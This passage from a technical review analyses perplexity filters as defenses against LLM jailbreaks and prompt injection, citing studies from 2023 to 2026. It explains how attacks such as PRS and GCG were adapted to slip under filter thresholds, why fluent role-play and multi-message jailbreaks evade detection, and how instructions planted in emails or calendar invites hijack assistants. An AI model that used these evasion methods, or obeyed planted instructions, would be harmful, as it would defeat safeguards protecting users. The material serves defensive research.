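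Even at a gap of four, the filter raises more than ten false alarms for every attack it catches. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) makes a similar calculation for a defense that catches 90 percent of attacks, with the same false positive rate and share of attacks. Only 8.3 percent of that defense's interventions are justified, but cutting the false positive rate to 0.1 percent raises this to 47.4 percent.

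A stricter threshold helps only while the gap is wide. In the bell-curve example, a false positive rate of 0.01 percent means about 100 false alarms per million prompts. With a gap of four standard deviations, the filter catches about 610 of the 1,000 attacks, so most of the prompts it flags are attacks. With a gap of one standard deviation, it catches about three attacks.

Axelsson worked through the same problem for a small computer network in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He assumed a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At that false positive rate, a detector that caught only 70 percent of intrusions would still have about 58 percent real alarms, so the false positive rate matters far more than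 the detection rate. Drawing on studies of industrial plant operators, Axelsson expected most people to stop trusting a system if half its alarms were false.

Detectors trained to recognize attacks can also raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested detectors of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model will process. When one input in ten was an attack, attacks made up 89 percent of the inputs flagged by one detector and 81 percent of those flagged by another. If only one input in a thousand were an attack, those shares would fall to 7.0 and 3.8 percent.

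The mix of harmless inputs can matter as much as the rarity of attacks. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 on data where 2 percent of cases were attacks. With the threshold set to catch about 80 percent of attacks, only 7.6 percent of its alerts were correct. That share rose to 11.7 percent when all the non-attacks were plainly benign, and fell to 3.9 percent when they were all "hard negatives", which are easily mistaken for attacks.

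Defenders can improve these odds by checking only inputs where an attack is more likely or would do more harm. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* suggests checking only high-value decisions, for example with a callback before a large money transfer.

Defenders can also judge several inputs together. Chakraborty and colleagues argue that a small total variation distance makes detection hard for one text but not for a large collection from the same source. In the bell-curve example, averaging the scores of 16 independent prompts makes both curves a quarter as wide. The gap between them grows from one standard deviation to four, and the detection rate rises from 9 to 95 percent. This works for an account that sends only attacks. It helps much less when one attack arrives among many ordinary requests, because the harmless scores dilute the attack's score in the average. Collecting more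 prompts doesn't help if attack scores have exactly the same distribution as harmless ones.

### Probable text is not typical text

The bell-curve example assumes that attacks score higher than harmless prompts. A one-sided perplexity threshold depends on the same assumption. It flags text only for being too surprising, so it treats the most probable text as the safest, even though people rarely write such text.

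Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Typical Sampling*, illustrate this with a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. But there are about $10^{28}$ such sequences, so a result near 60 heads is expected, and 100 heads would surprise almost anyone. The perplexity of 100 heads is 1.67, compared with 1.96 for a sequence with 60, so a filter that flags high perplexity would treat 100 heads as less suspicious.

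Information theorists call the sequences one should expect the typical set. Their average surprise per symbol is close to $H$, the long-run entropy per symbol of the source:

$$\left|-\frac{1}{n}\log_2 p(x)-H\right|<\varepsilon$$

For long sequences, the typical set contains nearly all the probability, but often not the most probable sequence. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024) prove a similar result for language models in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*. When a model generates a long text, the logarithm of the text's perplexity under that model approaches the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions. They also show that texts with this property make up a vanishingly small share of all grammatical texts. The theorem applies to text the model itself generated, so human writing doesn't have to follow the same pattern.

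Experiments with older models found large differences between human writing and highly probable text. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) compared human writing with the output of beam search, a method that looks for highly probable continuations, and found that the human text had a much lower average probability per token. The model also gave high probabilities to repetitive loops, which people rarely write. The paper conjectures that people avoid stating the obvious, so they keep choosing less predictable words that convey more.

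*Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) found that when a model always chose the most probable next token, 43 percent of the short token sequences in its output were repeats, compared with 0.5 percent in human text. Meister and colleagues cite a machine translation result in which the most probable output was usually an empty string. Newer models may repeat themselves less, but the coin example doesn't depend on any flaw in the model.

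A one-sided threshold therefore tests only for surprising text, but text can be unnatural in other ways. A page that repeats the same sentence fifty times would probably pass. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) proposes checking whether an input belongs to the typical set, which means flagging unusually low scores as well as unusually high ones. This test could catch the repeated sentence, but it could also flag harmless boilerplate, such as standard contract clauses, and it would still miss an attack with a typical perplexity.

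### What decides whether a filter holds

The total variation bound shows what happens if attack scores match ordinary ones, but not whether an attacker can make them match. That depends partly on how many natural texts also serve the attacker's purpose. If none did, every working attack would look strange in some way, and a filter that measured the right feature could catch them all.

A source with a perplexity of 20 has roughly $20^{50}$, or $10^{65}$, typical texts of 50 tokens, by the standard estimate of a typical set's size. Even if only one in $10^{20}$ of them worked as an attack, there would still be $10^{45}$ attacks. That fraction is hypothetical, but fluent attacks do exist. The ones Pratap and colleagues collected had perplexities at or below the range for harmless prompts, so no perplexity threshold could catch them without discarding most harmless prompts.

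The attacker still has to find one of these texts, and requiring the text to be fluent makes the search harder. A filter may therefore work only until search methods improve. Measuring how much protection this difficulty provides requires experiments with actual attacks, which researchers have run since 2023.

An attacker who knows which statistic the filter uses can test a text against it before sending. Keeping the statistic secret forces the attacker to guess which features the filter measures, which helps against attacks that remain unusual in some way. But if attack texts as a whole follow the same distribution as ordinary texts, the data-processing inequality implies that any statistic, including a secret one, also has the same distribution for both.

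Finally, a filter works better when ordinary inputs are similar to one another. In the earlier example with a gap of four standard deviations, the filter caught 95 percent of attacks. If the harmless scores are spread twice as widely and the attack scores stay the same, keeping the false positive rate at 1 percent requires a threshold above the average attack score, and the detection rate falls to about 26 percent. A bank's assistant that receives mostly short English questions about accounts can therefore use a much lower perplexity threshold than a general chatbot that also receives code, chemistry homework and Finnish. Alshaalan and Rodrigues built test sets for an even harder situation, in which harmless prompts tend to have higher perplexities than attacks. A filter that flags high perplexity would then tend to flag harmless prompts before attacks.

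## Attacks optimized to pass the filter: results from 2023 to 2025

Experiments in 2023 suggested that attackers would struggle to find text that both passed a filter and worked on the model. By 2025, a larger test had found that the strongest attack lost little of its effectiveness when its text also had to pass a filter. Better attacks and a more lenient filter each explain part of this change.

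### The verdict in 2023

Jain and colleagues first tested GCG strings, optimized without regard to the filter, on five small chat models. Without a filter, the attack succeeded 96 percent of the time on Guanaco, 79 percent on Vicuna, 70 percent on Falcon, 12 percent on MPT and 4 percent on ChatGLM. The windowed perplexity filter stopped every string. The whole-prompt filter did too, except on ChatGLM, where it let about 1 percent through.

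They then assumed an attacker who knew everything about the filter and added a fluency constraint to the attack. As they strengthened the constraint, the strings became more predictable but worked less often. At the strongest level they considered usable, nearly all the attacks passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20 percent passed the windowed filter, where the request's ordinary words diluted the string's score much less. At that level, the attack worked about as often as sending the harmful request without an attack string, which succeeded 5 percent of the time on Vicuna and 31 percent on Guanaco.

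In another experiment in the same paper, Jain and colleagues tested attack strings of three lengths. Strings of the best length succeeded 52 percent of the time and passed the windowed filter 32 percent of the time. An attack has to do both, so at most 32 percent of these attempts could have worked against a filtered model. That is much lower than the unfiltered rates for Vicuna and Guanaco, but a persistent attacker could still succeed.

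These results surprised Jain and colleagues because similar detectors for images had failed. An attacker can adjust thousands of pixels by tiny amounts, which leaves plenty of freedom to fool both a classifier and its detector. In text, an attacker can only change whole tokens, and the attacks of 2023 needed 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks on images. Jain and colleagues concluded that the filter worked even against an attacker who knew about it, but only "with currently available optimizers". They wrote that the weakness of these search methods "may rapidly change in the future. Or it may not." If the methods improved, they expected language models to be in much the same position as image classifiers.

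Even the near-perfect detection of unadapted attacks depended on the threshold. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, compared 13 defenses on Llama 3 8B, including a whole-prompt perplexity filter. Like Jain and colleagues, they set the threshold at the highest perplexity in a collection of harmful requests, but they used a different collection. Their filter let through 62 percent of GCG attacks and every attempt from eight other kinds of attack. Similarly, the perplexity detector that Pratap and colleagues audited never flagged attacks in ordinary language.

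The average attack success rate was about 24 percent with or without this filter, although the filter raised the fewest false alarms of the 13 defenses. When a threshold is based on a maximum, one oddly worded request in the collection can make the filter very lenient, which may explain why the same rule gave such different results.

### A larger test

*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) describes an n-gram filter built to compare attacks under the same conditions, even when they differ widely in readability and in the computation they require. The filter uses counts of bigrams, or pairs of neighboring tokens, from a trillion tokens of web pages, books, scientific papers, forum posts and program code. It computes perplexity over every stretch of eight tokens and rejects a prompt if the perplexity of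 any stretch reaches 38,276. Counting sequences longer than two tokens made the filter worse, because more of the sequences in ordinary text were then missing from the counts.

The paper sets this threshold so that 99.9 percent of ordinary text would pass. It calls this share the "true positive rate" because it treats ordinary text as the positive class. In the usual terms of attack detection, this is a false positive rate of 0.1 percent.

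The filter has to be very lenient to accept that much ordinary text. It uses the Llama 2 tokenizer, which has 32,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would assign any text a perplexity of 32,000. The filter accepts some stretches with a higher perplexity than that, which means its bigram model predicts them worse than uniform guessing would.

Boreiko and colleagues tested five attacks on ten open models, using 300 harmful requests and the same safety instructions for every model. GCG and PRS, a random-search attack, normally ignore readability, while AutoDAN, BEAST and PAIR aim for fluent text. They ran each attack in its original form and in an adapted form that took the filter's rules into account while searching. They tried several adaptations of each attack and reported the best. The table gives the average success rates across the ten models.

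| Attack | No filter | Filter, original attack | Filter, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 9% | 10% |

(The paper prints 9 percent as the average for original GCG attacks with the filter, but the ten results behind it average about 1 percent.)

The filter reduced the success rate of the original PRS attack from 89 percent to zero, but reduced that of the adapted version by only seven percentage points. Testing only the original attacks would therefore have made the filter look like a complete defense against PRS.

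The three attacks designed for fluency mostly passed the filter without adaptation, but they were weak to begin with. GCG did better on average than each of them, even after it was adapted to pass the filter. An attacker facing this filter would therefore have done better to adapt a strong gibberish attack until its text just passed than to choose an attack designed to read well. This ranking may change, because AutoDAN and PAIR used another language model, Mixtral, to help write their text, and a more capable model could improve them.

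The GCG results are the closest comparison with those of Jain and colleagues, who found in 2023 that a fluency constraint made the same attack useless. In the later study, adapted GCG kept most of its success, with its rate falling only from 70 to 60 percent on a larger version of Vicuna. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different filters and models, but it suggests that the 2023 result came partly from how Jain and colleagues adapted the attack and partly from the limits of the search method.

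The filter's effect also varied widely between models. It reduced the success of adapted PRS from 82 to 63 percent on Llama 2 7B, but only from 97 to 96 percent on the newer Llama 3.1 8B, and not at all on Starling. Boreiko and colleagues found that PRS used more common bigrams against Llama 3.1 even before adaptation. They suggest that Llama 3.1's developers may have trained it to resist gibberish. If so, attacks that worked on it already had to look more ordinary, so adding the filter made little difference.

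Gemma 7B resisted PRS best, but the filter made little difference. The attack succeeded 46 percent of the time without the filter and 45 percent with it. Gemma often began to comply and then refused almost immediately.

A language model classified each attack in the table as successful or not. When Boreiko and colleagues labeled 2,000 responses by hand, its labels matched theirs on 92 percent. It missed 18 percent of the responses they considered successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted 4 percent of the others as successful. These errors could easily hide or create a difference of one or two percentage points, but not the gap between 0 and 82 percent.

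### Passing the filter without reading naturally

Boreiko and colleagues found that adapting the PRS strings for Llama 2 7B lowered their median bigram perplexity from about 12 million to 36,045, just under the filter's threshold of 38,276. Most of the adapted strings were only about as predictable as the filter required.

The adapted strings still had very high perplexity under Llama 2, a better model. Their median was about 56,000, compared with about 784,000 for the original strings. A windowed filter using Llama 2 could accept 99.9 percent of ordinary text with a threshold of 5,000, so it would probably reject most of the adapted strings. Ordinary text generally has a higher bigram score than Llama 2 score. The adapted strings had a lower bigram score because the attack had reduced it much more than the Llama 2 score.

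A bigram filter checks only neighboring tokens, so text can pass it without making sense. In "on the way to be a good morning of the end", each word commonly follows the one before it, but the whole phrase means nothing. The original PRS attack on Llama 2 relied heavily on bigrams that never occurred in the trillion-token collection, while the adapted attack mostly used bigrams that did occur but didn't combine them into readable sentences. For most of the models, successful strings from PRS and GCG drew on bigrams found in program code. A filter for a general chatbot has to accept code, so it can't treat such bigrams as evidence of an attack.

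Even a very low perplexity under a large neural model doesn't guarantee readable text. Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *FLRT*, reported success rates above 93 percent on three models with perplexities below 33, but found that text optimized for low perplexity could look nonsensical to people. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020) reported a similar result for generated text not designed as an attack: people generally preferred sentences that a model considered more probable, but rated the most probable ones surprisingly poorly.

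Perplexity can still be a useful measure of fluency. In *How Toxic Can You Get?* (2025), 81 people compared the fluency of prompts from four sources. Their judgments broadly matched the perplexities from a model that counted five-token sequences in English novels. People found the prompts from a human-checked reference set most fluent, and these also had some of the lowest perplexities. Agreement between the raters varied from slight to moderate, and they had no clear preference between existing jailbreak prompts and AutoDAN's.

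These findings are compatible because the raters compared prompts that nobody had optimized against the scoring model, and in such prompts low perplexity and readability tend to go together. An attacker who optimizes for the score can lower perplexity without making the text much easier to read. A human reviewer, or a filter using a different statistic, may then catch an attack that the first filter missed.

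### What the constraint costs attackers

A filter can also help by increasing the computation an attack needs. Boreiko and colleagues ran the strongest attack, PRS, against Llama 2 7B on 50 of the requests and counted the arithmetic operations needed to produce each attack. They compared their bigram filter with filters that use Llama 2's own perplexity scores. All the filters had thresholds that accepted 99.9 percent of ordinary prompts.

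| Filter | Success of adapted PRS | Median operations per attack |
|---|---|---|
| None (original attack) | 90% | $3.4\times10^{16}$ |
| Bigram | 62% | $5.2\times10^{16}$ |
| Llama 2, windowed | 62% | $2.3\times10^{17}$ |
| Llama 2, whole prompt | 62% | $2.3\times10^{17}$ |

Boreiko and colleagues tested the whole-prompt filter with the attacks they had adapted to the windowed filter, and all of them passed it. They had given these attacks a smaller search budget to save computing time, so a longer search might have succeeded more often.

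The bigram filter raised the median amount of computation needed for an attack by about half, while the Llama 2 filters, which run a neural network, raised it almost sevenfold. On a processor that sustained a hundred trillion operations per second, the median attack would take about 6 minutes without a filter, 9 minutes with the bigram filter and 39 minutes with a Llama 2 filter.

How well this extra computation deters attacks depends on the attacker. Jain and colleagues argue that computation is the most realistic limit on attackers, since a prompt can be almost any length and people don't normally inspect it. On this view, a defense is valuable if it makes attacks require much more computation, even if it can't stop them all. A sevenfold increase could matter to someone who needs thousands of separate attacks, but 39 minutes is unlikely to deter someone who wants a single answer.

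Boreiko and colleagues are more skeptical, warning that a slow filter can create a false sense of security if researchers run out of computing time before finding the attacks that would defeat it. The two Llama 2 filters fit this warning, since they made attacks take much more computing time than the bigram filter did but didn't reduce their success any further. Boreiko and colleagues therefore prefer fast filters for research, because testers can then search thoroughly, which makes a low attack success rate better evidence that the model is robust.

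The compute needed for a single attack also overstates the burden on attackers who can reuse their work. By Boreiko and colleagues' measure, an attack copied from a list of existing jailbreaks would require no compute. They also tested attacks built against Llama 2 7B on six other models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. Many still worked, though Llama 3.1 405B resisted them best. An attacker could therefore run the search once, on a small open model, and use the result against other models.

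Search methods are also improving. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents designed attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 earlier ones, though the tests were on models trained for safety rather than on perplexity filters.

### The price of a stricter threshold

The bigram filter did much better when Boreiko and colleagues lowered the share of ordinary text it accepted from 99.9 to 95 percent. Adapted PRS then succeeded against Llama 2 7B about 25 percent of the time at most, compared with 62 percent at the 99.9 percent setting and 90 percent with no filter.

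This result makes the contrast with 2023 less stark. Jain and colleagues' filters flagged about 6 and 9 percent of harmless prompts, so they were closer in strictness to the 95 percent version than to the 99.9 percent one. Adapted PRS defeated the 99.9 percent version 82 percent of the time, but that version was far more lenient than the filters that had seemed to work in 2023. The 95 percent version, whose false positive rate was roughly similar to theirs, also gave substantial protection, at least on Llama 2.

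It is unclear how far this protection extends. Boreiko and colleagues tested the stricter thresholds on 50 requests to Llama 2 7B, the model on which the lenient filter had the largest effect. PRS lost only one point on Llama 3.1 8B at the lenient threshold, so a stricter threshold might help less on that model. Boreiko and colleagues also note that their attacks worked less well as the threshold tightened and that a better-adapted attack might succeed more often.

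The stricter threshold would also wrongly reject about 50,000 of every million harmless prompts, compared with about 1,000 under the lenient one. Boreiko and colleagues acknowledge that this might be unacceptable in practice. In their test on a collection of ordinary instructions, about 99.9 percent passed the lenient threshold, but those prompts averaged only 30 tokens, and longer ones would probably be rejected more often.

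Even the lenient threshold rejects many ordinary texts in some languages other than English. Boreiko and colleagues translated their 300 test requests and counted how many the filter rejected. The requests ask for harmful things but are worded normally, so each rejection is a false alarm for a filter meant to detect unnatural text. The filter rejected only one of the 300 requests in English, but 69 percent in Finnish, 60 percent in Hungarian, and about 52 percent in Polish and Czech. It rejected 38 percent in French, 29 percent in German, 26 percent in Spanish and 17 percent in Turkish. It rejected only 1 percent in Russian, one request in Japanese, and none in Korean or Chinese.

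Boreiko and colleagues attribute much of this pattern to word structure. Finnish and Hungarian words take many endings, which produce token combinations that seldom occur in mostly English text. The researchers describe the rejection rates for languages with simpler word structure as relatively low, but a chatbot that rejected more than a third of French requests would be of little use to French speakers.

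Russian also has many word endings, yet the filter had a low rejection rate for it, so word structure doesn't explain the result. The tokenizer may matter more, because it probably splits Russian, Japanese, Korean and Chinese into small pieces whose combinations recur often, even in a collection with little text in those languages. The test measured only false alarms, so the low rejection rates don't show that the filter would catch attacks in those languages.

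A lower threshold can only increase these rejection rates. The version that accepts 95 percent of the mostly English reference text would reject at least 69 percent of the Finnish requests and 38 percent of the French ones, and probably many more.

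## Attacks written in ordinary language from the start

A perplexity filter makes it harder to find a working GCG string, but it doesn't hinder someone who writes a jailbreak as a story, because the story is already ordinary text.

Changing a few characters can ruin a GCG string because the attack depends on its exact tokens. A role-play relies instead on the situation it describes, which its author could have conveyed in many other words. The whole text builds up that situation, so there is no strange passage for a filter to find.

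An August 2026 audit by Pratap and colleagues supports this account. It tested perplexity filtering and four defenses that alter the prompt and had done well against machine-made attack strings. Without any defense, the audit's fluent jailbreaks succeeded an average of 13.33 percent of the time across six models.

- SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, changes characters at random in each, and takes a majority vote over the model's responses. In its developers' tests, it cut GCG's success rate to below 1 percent. In the audit, the success rate was 15.17 percent.
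- Erase-and-Check deletes text from the end of the prompt and runs a safety filter on what remains. The success rate was 13.16 percent whether it deleted a tenth of the prompt or half of it, which was about 200 tokens.
- Semantic Smoothing rewrites the prompt in other words and also takes a vote. The success rate was 16 percent.
- Self-Denoised Smoothing hides 30 percent of the prompt's tokens, has the model fill the gaps, and takes a vote over several such copies. The success rate was 10.66 percent. It fell from 56 to 28 percent on one model but rose from 24 to 36 percent on another.

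The small differences between these averages mean little, because results for individual models moved in both directions. But if the attacks had depended on specific characters, endings or wording, at least one of these defenses should have stopped most of them.

### No detections in 3,000 records

Pratap and colleagues collected 100 prompts from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub and Discord, and added some of their own. They ran six open-weight models on a local workstation without the moderation that commercial services add. They assumed an attacker who could only send prompts and read the answers, and who did not know which defense was in place. A safety classifier judged whether each attack had succeeded, and three people checked a subset of its labels.

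Before looking at the results, the researchers predicted that the perplexity filter would flag almost nothing. They tested it at five thresholds, counting each combination of prompt, model and threshold as one record. The filter flagged none of the 3,000 records, including the 346 in which the jailbreak succeeded.

The figure of 3,000 overstates the strength of this evidence. A prompt's perplexity under a fixed scoring model doesn't depend on which chatbot will receive it, and a prompt that passes the strictest threshold also passes the other four. The result is therefore closer to zero detections among 100 texts. By the audit's confidence interval method, zero out of 100 is compatible with a true detection rate of up to 3.7 percent, which would still be far too low to be useful.

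The choice of prompts is a more serious limit. Pratap and colleagues count a prompt as a semantic jailbreak only if its perplexity is in the ordinary range, so a detection rate near zero follows partly from the definition. The audit can't show what share of all jailbreaks in circulation a filter would miss, but it does show that fluent jailbreaks are easy to find in public and that some recent models comply with them.

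The handwritten jailbreaks that Alon and Kamfonas used in 2023 are a separate check because they came from an existing collection. When *Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy* scored them again, most had perplexities between 20 and 60, and a few reached about 150. A filter set at even the lower of Alon and Kamfonas's two thresholds, 400, would have let them all through.

The audit's filter did block 803 records, or 27 percent, but through a separate "token-ratio" rule that the paper barely describes. The table shows the success rates with and without the complete filter.

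| Model | No defense | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56% | 52% |
| Phi-4 14B | 24% | 11% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0% | 1.2% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 13.33% | 11.53% |

The average fell by 1.8 percentage points. If the token-ratio rule had blocked 27 percent of the attacks at random, the average should have fallen further, to about 9.8 percent. The rule may therefore have mostly stopped prompts that the models would have refused anyway.

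Chance may also explain the change. Gemma's success rate rose from zero to 5 percent, which a filter can't cause by blocking prompts, so the models' answers or the classifier's judgments must have varied between runs. A standard comparison of the two averages gives a p-value of about 0.2, so a difference at least this large would occur about one time in five even if the filter had no effect. Pratap and colleagues also didn't measure how many harmless prompts the token-ratio rule would block. If it blocked 27 percent of those too, it would be useless as a detector.

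Granite and Phi-4 account for 315 of the 346 successful records, so the audit's average success rate depends heavily on which six models it tested. With other models, the filter would still have detected none of the prompts, because it scores each prompt before any model answers it.

### The inverted boundary

Pratap and colleagues call their result an inverted detection boundary because the attacks scored at or below the range for harmless text instead of above it. Lowering the threshold would therefore flag code, misspellings and Finnish long before it flagged the jailbreaks.

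Reversing an inverted filter, so that it flags low perplexity instead of high, would not reliably separate attacks from harmless prompts, because their scores overlap. A well-written role-play attack can have the same perplexity as a well-written cover letter. Reversal would work perfectly only if every attack scored below every harmless prompt, in which case the original filter's AUROC would be 0 and the reversed filter's would be 1. NVIDIA's rule against long, predictable text comes close to this reversal, and it missed more than two-thirds of jailbreaks.

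None of the audit's tables gives the perplexities themselves, so it is unclear how much of its result is inversion and how much is overlap. Overlap has also appeared in tests on documents that an attacker plants for a model to retrieve. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.548 on one collection and warns that on another, flagging low perplexity would penalize the most reliable legitimate passages.

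### Instructions hidden in email

In the audit, the user is the attacker, but in Google DeepMind's tests of its Gemini models, the attacker plants instructions in an email that an innocent user's assistant reads.

Such an attack can look even more ordinary than a role-play jailbreak. It doesn't have to mention weapons or drugs, and it can resemble the requests to forward information that people email each other every day. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* points out that even a model that never produces harmful content could follow planted instructions, because they look legitimate.

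The researchers applied their perplexity filter only to the retrieved text, which keeps the rest of the conversation from diluting the score. On Gemini 1.5, it caught most of the attacks that use random-looking tokens but none of those generated by TAP or Actor Critic, two automated methods that search for natural-language instructions. The filter missed these attacks because their text contains no sudden jump in perplexity.

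The researchers also compared window sizes and found that 20 tokens gave the best balance between detections and false alarms. With that window, the filter caught 81 percent of attacks with no false positives and 90.5 percent at a false positive rate of 0.5 percent. These figures may be slightly optimistic because the researchers chose the window using the same data. The figures also cover only unreadable attacks, and changing the window size can't help the filter catch an attack that has no strange passage.

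False alarms would probably be more common in a real inbox. The researchers caution that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, and that one threshold and window may not suit every topic. Emails often contain links, and a single long tracking address can fill a 20-token window. The harmless examples in these tests were spam emails, so the results don't show how the filter would perform on a programmer's or a mathematician's correspondence.

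A later test on Gemini 2.0 measured whether attacks succeeded despite the filter, whose threshold allowed 1 percent false positives. The attacker planted instructions in a calendar invitation to obtain a passport number.

| Attack | No filter | Filter, original attack | Filter, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (readable) | 100% | 99.8% | 62.4% |
| Actor Critic (readable) | 96.8% | 65.4% | 75.0% |
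| Beam Search (random-looking tokens) | 98.6% | 97.8% | 68.0% |

The filter made almost no difference to the original TAP attack. The version that took the filter into account did much worse than the original, and the researchers suspect this is because the defended system gave the search poor guidance.

Beam Search is the attack the filter should catch, yet its best result hardly changed. This may be partly because the table reports only each attack's most successful text. If a filter catches 75 percent of an attacker's strings, independently of one another, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is about 94 percent. A filter with a high detection rate for single strings can therefore offer little protection against someone who makes several and keeps the best.

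Actor Critic's fall from 96.8 to 65.4 percent is harder to explain. The researchers expected the filter to help only against Beam Search. Some of Actor Critic's text may have been less ordinary than they assumed, or the difference may come from which texts the search happened to produce.

According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, in which a plausible story persuades someone to do what the attacker wants. One example that outside researchers reported to the company in 2025 worked half the time in testing. OpenAI writes that systems that classify inputs as malicious or normal don't usually catch fully developed attacks of this kind. It compares the task to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. A perplexity filter is even less suited to this task because it measures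 how predictable text is, and false statements can be as predictable as true ones.

### Whether the stated limit excuses the filter

Pratap and colleagues blame the absence of detections on how the perplexity filter was deployed rather than on its design. They say the filter works against the attacks it was built for, and that using it against others is a mistake.

Alon and Kamfonas state in both their list of contributions and their conclusion that their perplexity filter doesn't detect handwritten jailbreaks. They also discuss earlier attempts to make attack text fluent, and say that perplexity would not be relevant if such text scored the same as human writing. Wang and colleagues describe perplexity filtering as limited to attacks with unreadable strings. These papers give readers no reason to expect the filter to protect against role-play.

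But many people who deploy a filter will read only a summary or the product's documentation. Alon and Kamfonas's abstract reports that their classifier detected most attacks in the test set but doesn't mention the handwritten ones. NVIDIA tells users of its library that jailbreak attempts typically have higher perplexity, which is true of GCG strings but not of the handwritten attacks that Alon and Kamfonas tested. An NVIDIA tutorial recommends the company's perplexity rules as a low-cost alternative to a model-based check for malicious prompts. Even the audit is inconsistent about whether the filter's assumption was stated. One of its tables labels the assumption as stated, but its discussion groups the filter with defenses that failed because of unstated assumptions.

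Better documentation would solve only part of the problem. An operator can follow NVIDIA's advice to use its rules only for English, because the operator chooses which languages a service supports, but the operator cannot control whether attackers send gibberish.

The filter's design is sound for detecting unnatural attack strings, and the audit provides no evidence against it. But the design is flawed for detecting jailbreaks in general, and no deployment can correct this, because changing the threshold or the window can't separate attacks from ordinary prompts when their perplexity doesn't differ. The operator's mistake is to rely on the filter alone, without a defense based on meaning.

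A filter that stops only gibberish could be worth running if the model behind it resists attacks written in ordinary language. Granite complied with 56 of the audit's 100 prompts, so blocking gibberish would do little to hinder someone attacking it. Four other models refused all 100 prompts with no defense in place, so an unnatural string might be an attacker's best remaining option against them.

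Pratap and colleagues also tested attacks that spread a request over four messages, each of which could look harmless. The four models tested had refused every single-message attack, but these attacks succeeded 5 percent of the time on OLMo, 21 percent on Gemma, 35 percent on Qwen and 76 percent on DeepSeek, even when the conversation was monitored.

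## Following entropy token by token

Role-play jailbreaks contain no strange passage to find, but an attack string appended to a request has a starting point. Even if the string is fluent, the prompt switches there from a person's words to program-generated text. Whole-prompt perplexity can't detect the switch because averaging discards the order of the token scores. Alshaalan and Rodrigues built a detector that looks for it by tracking the model's next-token entropy through the prompt.

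They observed that ordinary messages, harmful or not, produce entropies similar to those of the developer's own instructions, whereas optimized attack text often raises the entropy and keeps it high. Their explanation is that an attacker who wants fluent text needs several plausible tokens to choose from, which exist only when the model is uncertain what comes next.

### A running total that resets

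Before each user's message, a chatbot reads a system prompt, which contains the developer's fixed instructions. The detector uses the entropies at its $m$ tokens, $H^{\mathrm{sys}}_1,\dots,H^{\mathrm{sys}}_m$, as a sample of normal text. It takes their median as the baseline and their typical distance from that median as the spread:

$$\hat\mu=\mathrm{median}(H^{\mathrm{sys}}_i),\qquad \hat\sigma=1.4826\cdot\mathrm{median}\left(|H^{\mathrm{sys}}_i-\hat\mu|\right)$$

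A few extreme tokens hardly affect either number. The factor 1.4826 makes the spread equal to the standard deviation when the entropies follow a bell curve. The detector then expresses the entropy $H_t$ at each token of the user's message as a number of spreads above or below the baseline, and adds the results to a running total that can't fall below zero:

$$Z_t=\frac{H_t-\hat\mu}{\hat\sigma},\qquad W_t=\max(0,\;W_{t-1}+Z_t-k),\qquad W_0=0$$

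It raises an alarm when $W_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. The slack $k$, a fixed amount subtracted at every token to dampen small rises, is zero in the main experiments.

Suppose the baseline is 2.5 bits, the spread is 0.5 bits and the threshold is 5. A message with six invented entropies then gives these totals:

| Token | Entropy in bits | Standardized entropy | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | −1 | 0 |
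| 2 | 3.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.0 | −3 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 4.0 | 3 | 6 |

The jump at token 2 has no lasting effect, because token 3 brings the total back to zero. The three high values at the end add up and trigger an alarm at token 6. The last reset was at token 3, so the detector estimates that the attack text began at token 4. If the same six entropies came in the order 4.0, 1.0, 3.5, 2.0, 3.5, 3.0, the total would never exceed 4 and there would be no alarm, even though the average entropy would be the same.

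E. S. Page proposed this kind of running total, called CUSUM (for "cumulative sum"), in 1954. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a 2021 survey by Xie, Zou and colleagues, contrasts it with an older quality-control chart that judges each measurement or batch separately. CUSUM's advantage is greatest when the change is small. In the survey's example, the average of a noisy series rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 measurements, too little to see in a plot of the raw data. CUSUM detects the change 60 measurements later. Halving the threshold would have produced a false alarm at measurement 112.

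CUSUM is also guaranteed to detect a change with essentially the shortest possible worst-case delay for a given rate of false alarms. But the guarantee that Xie and colleagues describe assumes that measurements are independent and that each step adds the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which on average lowers the total before the change and raises it afterward. Entropy isn't a likelihood ratio, and neighboring tokens in a text depend heavily on one another, so Alshaalan and Rodrigues don't claim this guarantee for their detector.

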